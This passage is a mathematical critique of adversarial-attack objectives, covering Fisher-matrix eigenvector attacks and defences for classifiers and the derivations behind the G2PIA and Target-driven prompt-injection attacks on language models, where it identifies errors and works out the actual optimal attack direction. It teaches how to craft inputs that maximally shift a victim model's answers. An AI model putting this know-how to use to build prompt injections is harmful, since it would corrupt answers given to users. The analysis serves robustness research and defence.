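An optimiser cannot instead maximise the KL divergence by gradient ascent from the clean input, because the gradient there is zero. The divergence is zero at the clean input and zero or positive everywhere else, so the clean input is a minimum. If q is the distribution after an attack input x', the gradient of KL(p||q) with respect to x' is Jᵀ(q − p), with J taken at x', and this is zero at the clean input because q equals p. A loss based on the correct label avoids this problem, because its gradient is zero only if the model is already certain of that label or the logits do not respond to the input.

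The search can start from a small random offset d. Close to the clean input the divergence is ½ dᵀFd, whose gradient is Fd, so an attacker who computes the gradient at d obtains Fd without computing F. Rescaling the result to the original small length and repeating the step is power iteration, a standard method for finding the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each multiplication by F scales the part along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. The first multiplication removes any part in the directions where F is zero. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the second, all others are zero, and the random start has equal parts of the top two eigenvectors, one multiplication gives a direction with 90% of the maximum of dᵀFd, and a second gives 97% (own arithmetic). The offset must be small enough for the approximation to hold but large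 enough that rounding errors are small relative to the gradient.

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) uses one such iteration on word embeddings. The method joins the embeddings of a text into one vector, adds a small random vector, and computes the gradient of the KL divergence at that point. The final perturbation points along this gradient and has a fixed length. This technique, called virtual adversarial training, comes from earlier work on images. It needs no correct label, because the model's own output on the clean text serves as the reference.

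Zhao and colleagues also use power iteration, but they compute each product from the gradients of the individual classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sample about 200 classes from the model's output. This cuts the time from 47.8 to 3.2 seconds. Computing all the eigenvectors of F directly was impossible at that size.

Wei and colleagues avoid iterating over the large matrix by solving a smaller problem exactly. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are the gradients g(1), …, g(K), one for each class, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the class probabilities. Then F = QΛQᵀ. For an image with n numbers this matrix is n × n, while

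B = Λ^½ QᵀQ Λ^½

is only K × K. If v is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, multiplying Bv = λv from the left by QΛ^½ gives F(QΛ^½v) = λ(QΛ^½v). So QΛ^½v is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue, as long as λ is not zero. On CIFAR-10, a 10 × 10 matrix replaces one of 3,072 × 3,072.

This method suits classifiers with few classes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, B would have ten billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and filling it would take one gradient per token (own arithmetic). Power iteration needs only one gradient per step, regardless of vocabulary size.

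### How far the approximation holds

A model with two tokens and one input number, x, shows how large the error can be. The first token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the sigmoid of x. F is then the single number p(1 − p), and the approximation is ½ p(1 − p)d². The table compares this approximation with the exact divergence (own calculations).

| Clean x | Clean p | Step d | Approximate KL | Exact KL | p after the step |
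|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −8 | 0.08 | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.017 | over 0.999 |

For an undecided model, the approximation is good for a step of 1 and about 50% too high for a step of 4. It can be much worse for a confident model. At x = 6, F is only 0.0025, so the formula predicts almost no effect. But a step of −8 reverses the model's answer, and the exact divergence is more than 25 times the prediction. A step of +8 makes the model even more confident, and the approximation is then too high.

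The reason becomes clear from an exact formula. If the attack changes the logits by u(v), then

KL(p||q) = ln Σ p(v) exp(u(v)) − Σ p(v)u(v).

To second order, this expression equals half the variance of u. But the exact expression has exponentials, so a token with a tiny clean probability can dominate the sum once its logit has risen far enough. The variance weights that token by its clean probability, so the token adds little to it. In the sigmoid case at x = 6, as the step grows more negative, the divergence rises slowly at first and then, after the answer has changed, by almost one nat per unit. The quadratic approximation stays below the divergence until the step is about 800 units long (own arithmetic).

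The same effect occurs with any number of tokens. The eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ add up to 1 − Σ p(v)², which is at most 2(1 − p(a)), where a is the most probable token. As p(a) approaches 1, the eigenvalues all shrink towards zero, and F shrinks with them unless the logits become more sensitive to the input.

The approximation may also pick the wrong direction, which matters more than underestimating the divergence. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.8999, 0.0001, 0.05 and 0.05, and an attacker can move the input along two axes. One unit along the first axis raises C's logit by 1 and lowers D's by 1. One unit along the second raises B's logit by 12. The variances of the logit changes are 0.1 and 0.0144, so the top eigenvector is the first axis, and an attacker who relies on it would move that way. A step of length 1 along the first axis produces a divergence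 of 0.053 nats and leaves A the most likely token, with a probability of 0.85. The same step along the second axis produces 2.85 nats and raises B's probability to 0.94 (own arithmetic).

A white-box attacker can reduce the problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the direction after each. In the sigmoid example, F rises from 0.0025 at x = 6 to 0.105 at x = 2 and 0.25 at x = 0, so the estimate improves as the attack approaches the point where the answer changes. A query-free attacker can't correct its direction this way because it gets no feedback from the model.

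The Target-driven Attack paper also places no limit on the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues require the attack vector z to have length 1, which keeps the objective finite but does not keep z close to x. If x also has length 1, the two can be up to 2 apart. Whether that is small depends on how the victim model responds to changes of that size.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested the eigenvector attack on three image datasets, using a different network for each. They compared it with the fast gradient method, which takes one step along the gradient of the label loss. For each attack, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that fooled the network.

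| Images | Fast gradient: mean smallest change | Eigenvector: mean smallest change | Fast gradient: images fooled | Eigenvector: images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector attack needs a smaller change in every case, but its advantage falls from 15% on MNIST to 2% on ImageNet (own arithmetic). A small gap would be expected when a network puts nearly all its probability on two classes. With only two classes, F has rank one and its top eigenvector lies along the gradient of the label loss, so the two attacks take the same step once the sign check has picked the harmful direction.

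On MNIST, the altered images also fooled other networks. Images made against two ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained versions of them 22.5% of the time on average. Images made against the adversarially trained versions fooled the ordinary networks 80.5% of the time on average, a result Zhao and colleagues call surprising and leave largely unexplained.

For 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest change that fooled the network fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rose. The sigmoid model has the same pattern, because when p is close to 1, F is about e^(−x), so the distance x to the point where the answer changes is about −ln F. At x = 6, −ln F is 6.005 (own arithmetic). A small eigenvalue can therefore be a good sign that an image is hard to attack, even where ½ λmax r² is a poor estimate of the effect of a large step.

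Zhao and colleagues used this to detect attacks. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate adversarial images from clean and randomly noisy ones using each image's 20 largest eigenvalues. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Across five attacks, the detector's AUC was 93.1% to 99.1% on MNIST and 80.2% to 99.5% on CIFAR-10. It beat a combination of two earlier detection measures in nine of the ten comparisons. Adversarial images probably have larger eigenvalues partly because many of them lie just past the point where the network's answer changes, where it assigns similar probabilities to competing answers.

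### Training more robust models

Researchers have mainly used this objective to train models whose outputs change less when the input changes slightly. During training, they look for the worst small change to each example, then adjust the weights so that the output stays the same or the label stays correct. The results below all concern classifiers of text or images, not language models that generate text.

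Miyato and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to classify reviews, news and encyclopedia pages. They penalised the KL divergence between its outputs on the clean and the altered embeddings. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed variance, because otherwise the network could have made the alterations insignificant by learning very large embeddings. The table gives test error rates for ordinary training, training against the label loss, and training against the KL divergence.

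| Texts | Ordinary | Label loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
| RCV1 (news) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia pages) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short review excerpts) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |

On IMDB, random changes to the embeddings lowered the error only to 6.78%, so the choice of direction matters. Much of the advantage over the label loss may come from extra data, since the KL penalty also works on texts without labels. On Rotten Tomatoes the penalty did harm, and Miyato and colleagues suspect that its contribution from millions of unlabelled reviews overwhelmed the signal from fewer than 10,000 labelled ones. They present the method only as a way to improve accuracy, not as a defence, because an altered embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker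 presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2021) refines the method for BERT, a transformer that researchers fine-tune for classification. It starts from a typical perturbation stored for each token in the vocabulary and allows larger changes to tokens with larger gradients. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, rose to 80.9 from a baseline that the paper reports as 78.3 in one place and 79.3 in another. Although the method has "virtual adversarial training" in its name, it maximises the label loss, so its gains are not evidence for the KL objective.

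They also tested the model with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The model classified 15.8% of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT, and TextFooler needed almost twice as many queries. But the model was also more accurate on the clean reviews in this test, at 98.9% against 90.9%, so the attack success rate fell only from 85.0% to 84.0% (my arithmetic). Training against changes in the embeddings therefore did little to protect against word substitutions.

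Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, try to make F itself smaller. They start from Zhao and colleagues' derivation, replace F with a smaller matrix that describes only the softmax outputs, and add that matrix's trace, Σ 1/p(k), to the training loss. They report that attacks fool the retrained networks less often while accuracy stays the same.

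This penalty does not track the largest eigenvalue of F, because it leaves out how strongly the outputs respond to the input. In the sigmoid model, moving from x = 0 to x = 6 raises the penalty from 4 to 405 while F falls from 0.25 to 0.0025 (own arithmetic), so minimising the penalty would push the model towards the larger F. The benefit may instead come from discouraging very confident outputs, which Shen and colleagues compare to label smoothing, a common training technique.

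Wei and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Target-driven Attack paper, argue that many training methods raise the loss without changing which class is most probable. Their structured confidence perturbation (SCP) trains the network on a mixture of clean images and images altered by one step along the top eigenvector. Their second method, single point perturbation (SPP), takes several gradient steps on the sum of the label loss and the KL divergence. The table compares both with two established methods, using a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. PGD training uses repeated gradient steps on the label loss, and TRADES penalises the largest KL divergence it can find. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

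| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Median largest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

SCP has the highest accuracy in both columns, though its lead over SPP under AutoAttack is small. SPP did better under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 60.33% against 55.25%. SPP was also slightly ahead under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 24.30% against 23.20% for the same network. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in estimating F with so many classes, but their algorithm computes F exactly for each image from all the classes. Their other explanations, underfitting and reliance on a single step, are therefore more convincing. All the methods did worse on a vision transformer than on the other networks,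 and the gradients varied more from batch to batch.

Wei and colleagues interpret SCP's small eigenvalues as evidence that training made the output less sensitive to changes along its worst direction. Greater confidence would also make the eigenvalues small, as in the sigmoid model, so they aren't enough to show that training had this effect. They also don't rank the methods by robustness, since TRADES has twice PGD's median and still does better under AutoAttack. The accuracy under attack is stronger evidence that SCP works, but it doesn't show how much the KL objective contributes. TRADES also maximises a KL divergence to find its altered images, but it trains on them differently from SPP and SCP.

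## The Gaussian assumption and the convex program

The matrix F depends on the victim's weights, so a query-free attacker can't compute it. In the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues avoid F by assuming that the victim's answers follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the question's embedding. The KL divergence then becomes a simple formula with one unknown matrix, S. Both papers replace the maximisation with a convex program, the minimisation of a bowl-shaped function over a set without dents. Such a program is easy to solve because every local minimum is global, but its solution is nearly the opposite of what the attacker wants.

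### From Gaussian answers to a Mahalanobis distance

Write z for the embedding of the attack text, and suppose that the victim's answer y follows a Gaussian distribution with mean x after the clean text and mean z after the attack text. Both distributions have the same covariance matrix S, which describes how widely the answers spread in each direction. The density after the clean text is

p(y|x) = C exp(−½ (y − x)ᵀS⁻¹(y − x)),

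where the constant C depends only on S and therefore cancels in the log-ratio:

ln p(y|x) − ln p(y|z) = ½ (y − z)ᵀS⁻¹(y − z) − ½ (y − x)ᵀS⁻¹(y − x).

Writing y − z as (y − x) − (z − x) and multiplying out turns the right-hand side into

½ (z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x) − (z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(y − x).

The KL divergence is the average of this expression over the answers to the clean text. Those answers have mean x, so the second term averages to zero, which leaves

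KL(p(y|x) || p(y|z)) = ½ (z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x).

Both papers call (z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x) the Mahalanobis distance, a name that more often refers to its square root. A change of length r along an eigenvector of the covariance S with eigenvalue s adds r²/s, so a change of a given length adds the most in the directions where the answers vary least.

The result agrees with the quadratic approximation. For this Gaussian, the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to x is S⁻¹(y − x), and averaging its outer product with itself gives F = S⁻¹SS⁻¹ = S⁻¹. The approximation is exact for changes of any size. In the Target-driven Attack paper, Zhang and colleagues also set F equal to S⁻¹, but without assuming a Gaussian. From there, the two papers solve the same problem.

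### What the assumption implies for a language model

A Gaussian centred on x peaks at x, which, taken literally, makes the question itself the victim's most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by starting from a discrete version, in which each text in a finite set of possible answers gets a probability proportional to exp(−½ (y − x)ᵀS⁻¹(y − x)). They argue that the question is not in the set, because questions and answers generally occupy separate regions of the embedding space. The most probable answer is then the candidate nearest to the question.

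Their reason is that relevant answers usually lie closer to the question than irrelevant ones. That may be true, but relevance doesn't determine which answer is correct. "105" and "104" are about equally relevant to an arithmetic problem, so the formula would give them similar probabilities, whereas a good model gives one a much higher probability than the other.

They then switch to a continuous Gaussian because it makes the KL divergence easy to calculate, though they acknowledge that real outputs are discrete. The switch can greatly change the result. Suppose S is the identity matrix, the question is at (0, 0.5), and the only possible answers are at (5, 1) and (5, −1). The discrete formula gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Moving the question to (3, 0.5) reduces the squared distance to both answers by the same amount, so their probabilities don't change and the KL divergence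 is zero. The continuous formula gives ½ × 3² = 4.5 nats. The two formulas nearly agree only when the question moves in the direction in which the answers differ. Moving it to (0, −0.5) gives 0.46 nats under the discrete formula and 0.50 under the continuous one (own arithmetic). If questions and answers do occupy separate regions, a question can move far towards or away from the answers without affecting which answer the model gives.

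A single S for all prompts also means that the victim is equally uncertain about every question and equally sensitive to changes in each. The sigmoid model does not behave this way, because its F shrinks as its predictions become more confident. The distance between two questions also does not reliably predict how much their answers differ. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Finland?" probably have similar embeddings but need different answers, while two very different wordings of the question about France need the same answer.

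A Gaussian also has only one peak, whereas a model may divide its probability between several answers. If two possible answers lie at −1 and +1 along some axis, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance peaks between them, where there may be no text. If the clean prompt gives the answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and an attack reverses them, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 19 = 2.65 nats. The Gaussian formula gives 1.8²/(2 × 0.19) = 8.53 nats, with the mean moving from −0.9 to 0.9 and the variance fixed at the clean distribution's 0.19. For a reversal of 0.6 and 0.4, the two figures are almost the same, at 0.081 and 0.083 (own arithmetic). The Gaussian formula is therefore least reliable for the large changes an attacker wants.

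Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, as the Target-driven Attack paper does, that they cannot confirm these assumptions for a language model. They present them as reasonable assumptions that let the theory guide the algorithm's design. The version they published at a data-mining conference in 2024 refers readers to this appendix for details but does not include it.

### From the sphere to a convex program

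For the rest of the derivation, suppose that the attacker knows S. Both papers require z to have length 1 to keep the distance finite, and they add that the direction of a text embedding matters more than its length, as the wide use of cosine similarity suggests. The same argument would apply to x, but neither derivation requires x to have length 1. The attacker's problem, called the sphere problem below, is to

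maximise (z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x) over all z with ‖z‖ = 1,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. Both papers say that this is equivalent to the ratio problem,

maximise (z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x) / ‖z‖² over all z other than zero.

The two problems are not equivalent, because the ratio has no maximum. As z shrinks towards zero, the numerator approaches xᵀS⁻¹x, which is positive, while the denominator approaches zero. With x = (3, 2) and S = diag(4, 1), the ratio is about 610 at z = (0.1, 0) and about 62,000 at z = (0.01, 0) (own arithmetic). The problems would be equivalent if the numerator were zᵀS⁻¹z, because doubling z would then quadruple both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio would depend only on the direction of z, and the attacker could choose any length. The actual numerator also contains x, which does not change with z. To make the problems equivalent, it would need ‖z‖x in place of x.

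The last step replaces the ratio problem with the convex program:

minimise ‖z‖² over all z with (z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x) ≤ 1.

The idea behind this step is sound for ratios that depend only on direction, because an attacker can make them large by fixing the numerator at 1 and minimising the denominator. A larger numerator only increases the ratio, so the constraint could also be "at least 1". Both papers use "at most 1", which rules out the large distances that the attacker wants.

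The change of sign makes the program convex. The points at a distance of at most 1 from x fill an ellipsoid, and the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The points at a distance of at least 1 lie on or outside its surface, and a line between two of them can pass through the interior. Zhang and colleagues note that the sphere problem is not convex and then present the program as a convex form of it. Correcting the sign wouldn't be enough, because of the earlier mistake with the ratio. If x is at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, z = 0 satisfies the "at least 1" constraint and has the smallest possible length.

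Under the Gaussian assumption, a distance of at most 1 means a KL divergence of at most half a nat, so a program meant to maximise the divergence instead limits it. All points on the surface of the ellipsoid have the same divergence. The program picks the shortest vector z on that surface, but the length of z is unrelated to how much the answer changes.

Keeping z near x may help preserve the question's meaning, but the attacker still needs an objective that measures the effect on the victim.

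### The closed form and the algorithm

Because the program is convex, a Lagrange multiplier λ is enough to find its solution. Setting the derivative of

zᵀz + λ[(z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x) − 1]

to zero gives z + λS⁻¹(z − x) = 0. Multiplying by S and collecting the terms in z gives (S + λI)z = λx, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

z = (S + λI)⁻¹λx.

Requiring the distance to be exactly 1 determines λ. If x is less than 1 from the origin, the ellipsoid contains the origin and the solution is z = 0.

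In coordinates along the eigenvectors of S, the formula becomes zᵢ = λxᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), where sᵢ is the eigenvalue for coordinate i. With λ positive, every coordinate keeps its sign but shrinks towards zero, by a larger fraction where sᵢ is larger. The solution is therefore shorter than x and tilted away from the directions in which the answers vary most. If all the eigenvalues are equal, z points in the same direction as x, and an attacker who cares only about direction would get the clean text back.

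G2PIA never evaluates this formula, because S is unknown. In the Target-driven Attack paper, Zhang and colleagues estimate S from the embeddings and solve the program with projected gradient descent, a method that alternates a downhill step with a return to the permitted set. They factor S as LLᵀ, with L a lower-triangular matrix (the Cholesky decomposition), and write z = Lt + x. The ellipsoid then becomes the unit ball ‖t‖ ≤ 1, and the program becomes

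minimise ‖Lt + x‖² over all t with ‖t‖ ≤ 1.

Starting from a random t, the algorithm repeats two operations:

t ← t − αLᵀ(Lt + x), and then t ← t/‖t‖.

The step size α is 0.05. The algorithm stops when ‖Lᵀ(Lt + x)‖ is below 0.2 or after 1,000 repetitions, and returns z = Lt + x.

Dividing t by ‖t‖ gives the nearest permitted point when t is outside the ball, but it is wrong when t is inside, because t is already permitted and should stay where it is. The projection should divide t by the larger of 1 and ‖t‖. Zhang and colleagues derive the right length for each case in an appendix, but then give t/‖t‖ as the answer for both. The version they published at the 2024 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence has the same projection.

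If the ellipsoid does not contain the origin, its closest point to the origin is on the surface, so the error need not change the final answer. But the search is now restricted to the surface of the ball, which is not convex, so convexity no longer guarantees that the algorithm finds the global minimum.

If the ellipsoid does contain the origin, the algorithm can't reach the solution. In one dimension, with x = 1 and S = 4, the solution is z = 0. Dividing by ‖t‖ makes t either −1 or 1. A random start below 0.125 leads to z = −1, and one above it leads to z = 3 (own arithmetic). For the attacker, −1 is the best possible direction, as far from x as a vector of length 1 can be, and 3 is the worst, because scaling it to length 1 gives x itself.

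The stopping test measures the gradient without accounting for the constraint, but this gradient is not zero at a minimum on the surface of the ball. For the closed-form solution, (S + λI)z = λx implies Lᵀz = −λt, and since ‖t‖ = 1, the gradient in the test has length λ. Unless λ is below 0.2, the algorithm runs for all 1,000 repetitions, even if it found the answer much earlier. Testing how much t changes between repetitions would avoid this.

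### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues check their algorithm on x = (3, 2) with two covariance matrices, diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4). They report that it finds the point on each ellipse closest to the origin. This shows that the algorithm can solve the convex program, but not that the convex program solves the sphere problem. We can use the same example to test that too.

For S = diag(4, 1), the closed form gives z = (3λ/(4 + λ), 2λ/(1 + λ)). Substituting this into the constraint gives

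36/(4 + λ)² + 4/(1 + λ)² = 1,

which holds at λ = 2.955. The program's solution is therefore (1.27, 1.49). Its length is 1.96, so the attacker has to scale it to (0.65, 0.76) to meet the original requirement. The distance from x is then (0.65 − 3)²/4 + (0.76 − 2)² = 2.92. The table compares this with the other points on the unit circle. The KL divergence under the Gaussian assumption is half of each distance (own arithmetic).

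| S | Program's solution | Scaled to length 1 | Its distance from x | Smallest on the circle | Average on the circle | Largest on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | (1.27, 1.49) | (0.65, 0.76) | 2.92 | 2.85 | 6.88 | 11.45 |
| diag(1, 4) | (2.20, 0.81) | (0.94, 0.35) | 4.94 | 4.89 | 10.63 | 17.07 |

In both cases, the program's solution is almost the worst point on the circle for the attacker. Picking a direction at random would do more than twice as well on average. For S = diag(4, 1), the largest distance is at (−0.27, −0.96), roughly opposite the program's solution.

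This happens because the program minimises the wrong quantity, the distance to the origin from a point on an ellipse around x. The point it finds lies in much the same direction as the point on the unit circle closest to x, since both are near the line between the origin and x.

### Solving the sphere problem exactly

The sphere problem is not convex, so a local maximum may not be global, but it belongs to a well-studied class of problems that are still easy to solve. Optimisation researchers call minimising a quadratic function over a ball or sphere the trust-region subproblem. The name comes from methods that repeatedly approximate a complicated function with a quadratic one, which is treated as accurate only within a certain radius. The sphere problem has this form because maximising the distance is the same as minimising its negative. Requiring z to have length at most 1 instead of exactly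 1 gives the same maximum, since any z inside the ball can be moved in a straight line to the surface in a way that increases the distance.

Every maximum z satisfies the Lagrange condition S⁻¹(z − x) = μz for some number μ, but so do other points, including minima. *Minimizing a Quadratic over a Sphere* (Hager, 2001) takes from earlier work the extra requirement that identifies the global solution. For the sphere problem, a point z of length 1 is a global maximum exactly when it satisfies the Lagrange condition with μ at least as large as every eigenvalue of S⁻¹.

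In coordinates along the eigenvectors of S, the Lagrange condition gives zᵢ = xᵢ/(1 − μsᵢ). The length of z is 1 when

Σ xᵢ²/(μsᵢ − 1)² = 1.

This is an equation in a single unknown, however many dimensions the embedding has. The smallest eigenvalue of S, written s_min, gives S⁻¹ its largest eigenvalue, 1/s_min. As μ increases from 1/s_min, the left-hand side normally falls from infinity towards zero, so it equals 1 exactly once. Hager also gives upper and lower bounds for the multiplier. In the example with S = diag(4, 1), they place μ between 3 and 3.14, and the equation

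9/(4μ − 1)² + 4/(μ − 1)² = 1

has the solution μ = 3.07. This gives z = (−0.27, −0.96) and the maximum distance of 11.45 (own arithmetic).

There is one exception, called the hard case in optimisation. If x has no component along the eigenvectors with eigenvalue s_min, the left-hand side may be below 1 even at μ = 1/s_min. In that case the solution has this value of μ, and the missing length is added along one of those eigenvectors, in either direction. For example, with S = diag(4, 1) and x = (1.5, 0), both (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are global maxima (own arithmetic). An embedding computed from real text is unlikely to have a component of exactly zero along these eigenvectors.

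Hager considers solving the equation with a full set of eigenvectors practical only for small problems, and his paper develops a method for large ones. The embeddings in the Target-driven Attack paper have 768 numbers, so a computer can find all the eigenvectors of S quickly.

The closed form in the two papers can give the correct maximum, but only with a negative λ. Multiplying the Lagrange condition by S and setting λ = −1/μ gives (S + λI)z = λx, the same formula as before. With S = diag(4, 1), λ = 0.78 gives the point on the unit circle closest to x, and λ = −0.33 gives the farthest point (my own calculation). Both papers take λ to be positive, as the convex program requires.

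A genuine convex version of the problem also exists. For any μ above 1/s_min, consider the function

(z − x)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x) − μ(‖z‖² − 1).

On the unit sphere the last term is zero, so the function equals the distance there. Its maximum over all z, on or off the sphere, is therefore an upper bound on the largest distance. Calculating that maximum coordinate by coordinate gives the bound

g(μ) = μ + μ Σ xᵢ²/(μsᵢ − 1).

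The dual problem is to find the μ that minimises this bound, and it is convex. For S = diag(4, 1), the bound is 12.57 at μ = 2 and 11.73 at μ = 4. It is lowest at μ = 3.07, where it equals the actual maximum of 11.45 (own arithmetic). For many non-convex problems the lowest bound stays above the maximum, but here the two are equal, a property called strong duality. Wang and Xia (2014) note in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* that it holds both for the classical trust-region subproblem and for the version that fixes the length exactly.

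If the coordinates zᵢ and xᵢ along an eigenvector of S have the same sign, reversing the sign of zᵢ increases (zᵢ − xᵢ)² without changing the length of z. In the exact solution, each zᵢ must therefore be zero or opposite in sign to xᵢ, so the cosine similarity between z and x is negative for any S. The best attack text under this objective has an embedding that points away from the question's, if such a text exists. As with the original KL objective, that text would probably be unrelated to the question.

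The faulty projection can lead the algorithm towards this solution by accident. If x is (3, 2) scaled to length 1 and S = diag(4, 1), the ellipse contains the origin, and the correct solution of the convex program is z = 0. But the algorithm must end on the ellipse, whose closest point to the origin is (−0.09, −0.33). When scaled to length 1, that point is at a distance of 2.61 from x, slightly below the maximum of 2.62 (own arithmetic). Whether the ellipsoid contains the origin in practice depends on how the attacker estimates S.

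### Replacing the program with a fixed cosine

In G2PIA, Zhang and colleagues replace the convex program, which they say they can't solve without S, with a condition on the cosine similarity between z and x. The cosine must be within δ of a chosen value γ between 0 and 1. Their defaults are γ = 0.5, which did best in their own tests, and δ = 0.05, so the angle between the two embeddings must be between about 57 and 63 degrees.

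They justify the replacement with a drawing of an ellipse around x. As z moves along the side nearest the origin, the length of z first falls and then rises. In the caption, they describe the cosine as first rising and then falling, so the shortest z should correspond to some intermediate cosine. In the appendix, however, they describe the cosine as rising all the way, and the Target-driven Attack paper does the same.

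The two descriptions differ in the worked example. For S = diag(4, 1), the cosine rises to 1 at (1.8, 1.2), where the ellipse crosses the line from the origin to x, and then falls. It rises along the whole path only if the path ends before that crossing. The shortest z has a cosine of 0.96. No point on the ellipse has a cosine below 0.86, so no z can satisfy both the program's constraint and the default cosine condition (own arithmetic).

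Zhang and colleagues also argue that γ can't be 0 or 1. In the closed form, a cosine of 0 would require λ = 0 and hence z = 0, which corresponds to no meaningful text. A cosine of 1 would require x to be an eigenvector of S, which they treat as a contradiction because x can be the embedding of any text. But this only makes a cosine of 1 unusual, and if all the eigenvalues of S are equal, every x is an eigenvector. Their better argument is that two unit vectors with a cosine of 1 are identical and so represent the same text. None of these arguments is a reason to choose 0.5 over any other value between 0 and 1. The range also excludes every negative cosine, including that of the actual solution of the sphere problem.

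A fixed cosine does not determine the distance either. In two dimensions, two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with x = (3, 2), one on each side of x.

| Attack vector with cosine 0.5 | Distance if S = diag(4, 1) | Distance if S = diag(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.06, 1.00) | 3.35 | 9.64 |
| (0.90, −0.44) | 7.08 | 5.92 |

Switching from one covariance to the other reverses which vector is better (own arithmetic). In practice there are far more vectors to choose from, because the unit vectors at a fixed angle to x form a 766-dimensional surface for 768-dimensional embeddings.

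The cosine does determine the distance if S is the identity matrix and both vectors have length 1. The KL divergence is then 1 minus the cosine, so even in this case an attacker restricted to cosines between 0 and 1 should choose 0 rather than 0.5.

With the cosine condition in place, G2PIA has nothing left to maximise, so Zhang and colleagues write the final problem as minimising the constant 1, subject to that condition and the limit on the change in meaning. A language model writes candidate sentences until one has the required cosine, calculated with BERT embeddings. Neither condition depends on S or the victim model, so a sentence that meets both for GPT-4 also meets both for Llama 2.

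## Estimating the covariance without access to the model

G2PIA avoids the covariance matrix S by fixing a cosine. In the later Target-driven Attack paper, Zhang and colleagues keep S and estimate it from a batch of questions. They use this estimate in place of the Fisher matrix F, which they can't calculate without the victim model's weights.

For N questions with embeddings x₁, …, x_N, the Target-driven Attack problem is to

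maximise Σ (zᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹(zᵢ − xᵢ) over S and over all attack vectors zᵢ of length 1,

with S⁻¹ in place of F. This substitution requires F to have an inverse. If the rank of F is too low for that, S would need infinite variance in the directions where F is zero.

The maximisation over S also has no solution. Halving S doubles the objective without changing any attack vector, so the objective grows without limit as S shrinks towards zero. In practice, Zhang and colleagues minimise over S instead.

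### Deriving the update

Write dᵢ for the difference zᵢ − xᵢ. Minimising the summed distance alone would fail too, because the distances all approach zero as S grows. The paper therefore adds a penalty and, with the attack vectors fixed, minimises

Σ [dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ + ln det S] over S.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of S, so the penalty rises as S grows and stops it from growing for ever.

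To find the minimum, let H = S⁻¹. Since ln det S = −ln det H, the function becomes Σ dᵢᵀHdᵢ − N ln det H. The derivative of dᵢᵀHdᵢ with respect to H is dᵢdᵢᵀ, and that of ln det H is H⁻¹. Setting the total to zero gives Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = NH⁻¹, and hence

S = (1/N) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ.

This is the maximum-likelihood covariance of the differences if they come from a Gaussian with mean zero. The update fits S to the attack vectors the algorithm already has, which makes their differences from the clean embeddings as probable as possible under that Gaussian, although an attacker wants extreme differences.

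The algorithm starts by placing every zᵢ at the mean of the clean embeddings, which makes the first S the ordinary covariance of the questions. It then solves the convex program from the previous section for each zᵢ, recalculates S from the new differences, and repeats. It stops when S changes by less than 0.2 or after 1,000 rounds.

### A total that cannot change

The summed distance might seem a natural way to check whether the rounds are improving the attack. But right after each update, its value is the same for any set of attack vectors. Each distance dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of S⁻¹dᵢdᵢᵀ, so if the embeddings have n numbers and S has an inverse,

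Σ dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ = tr(S⁻¹ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ) = tr(S⁻¹NS) = Nn.

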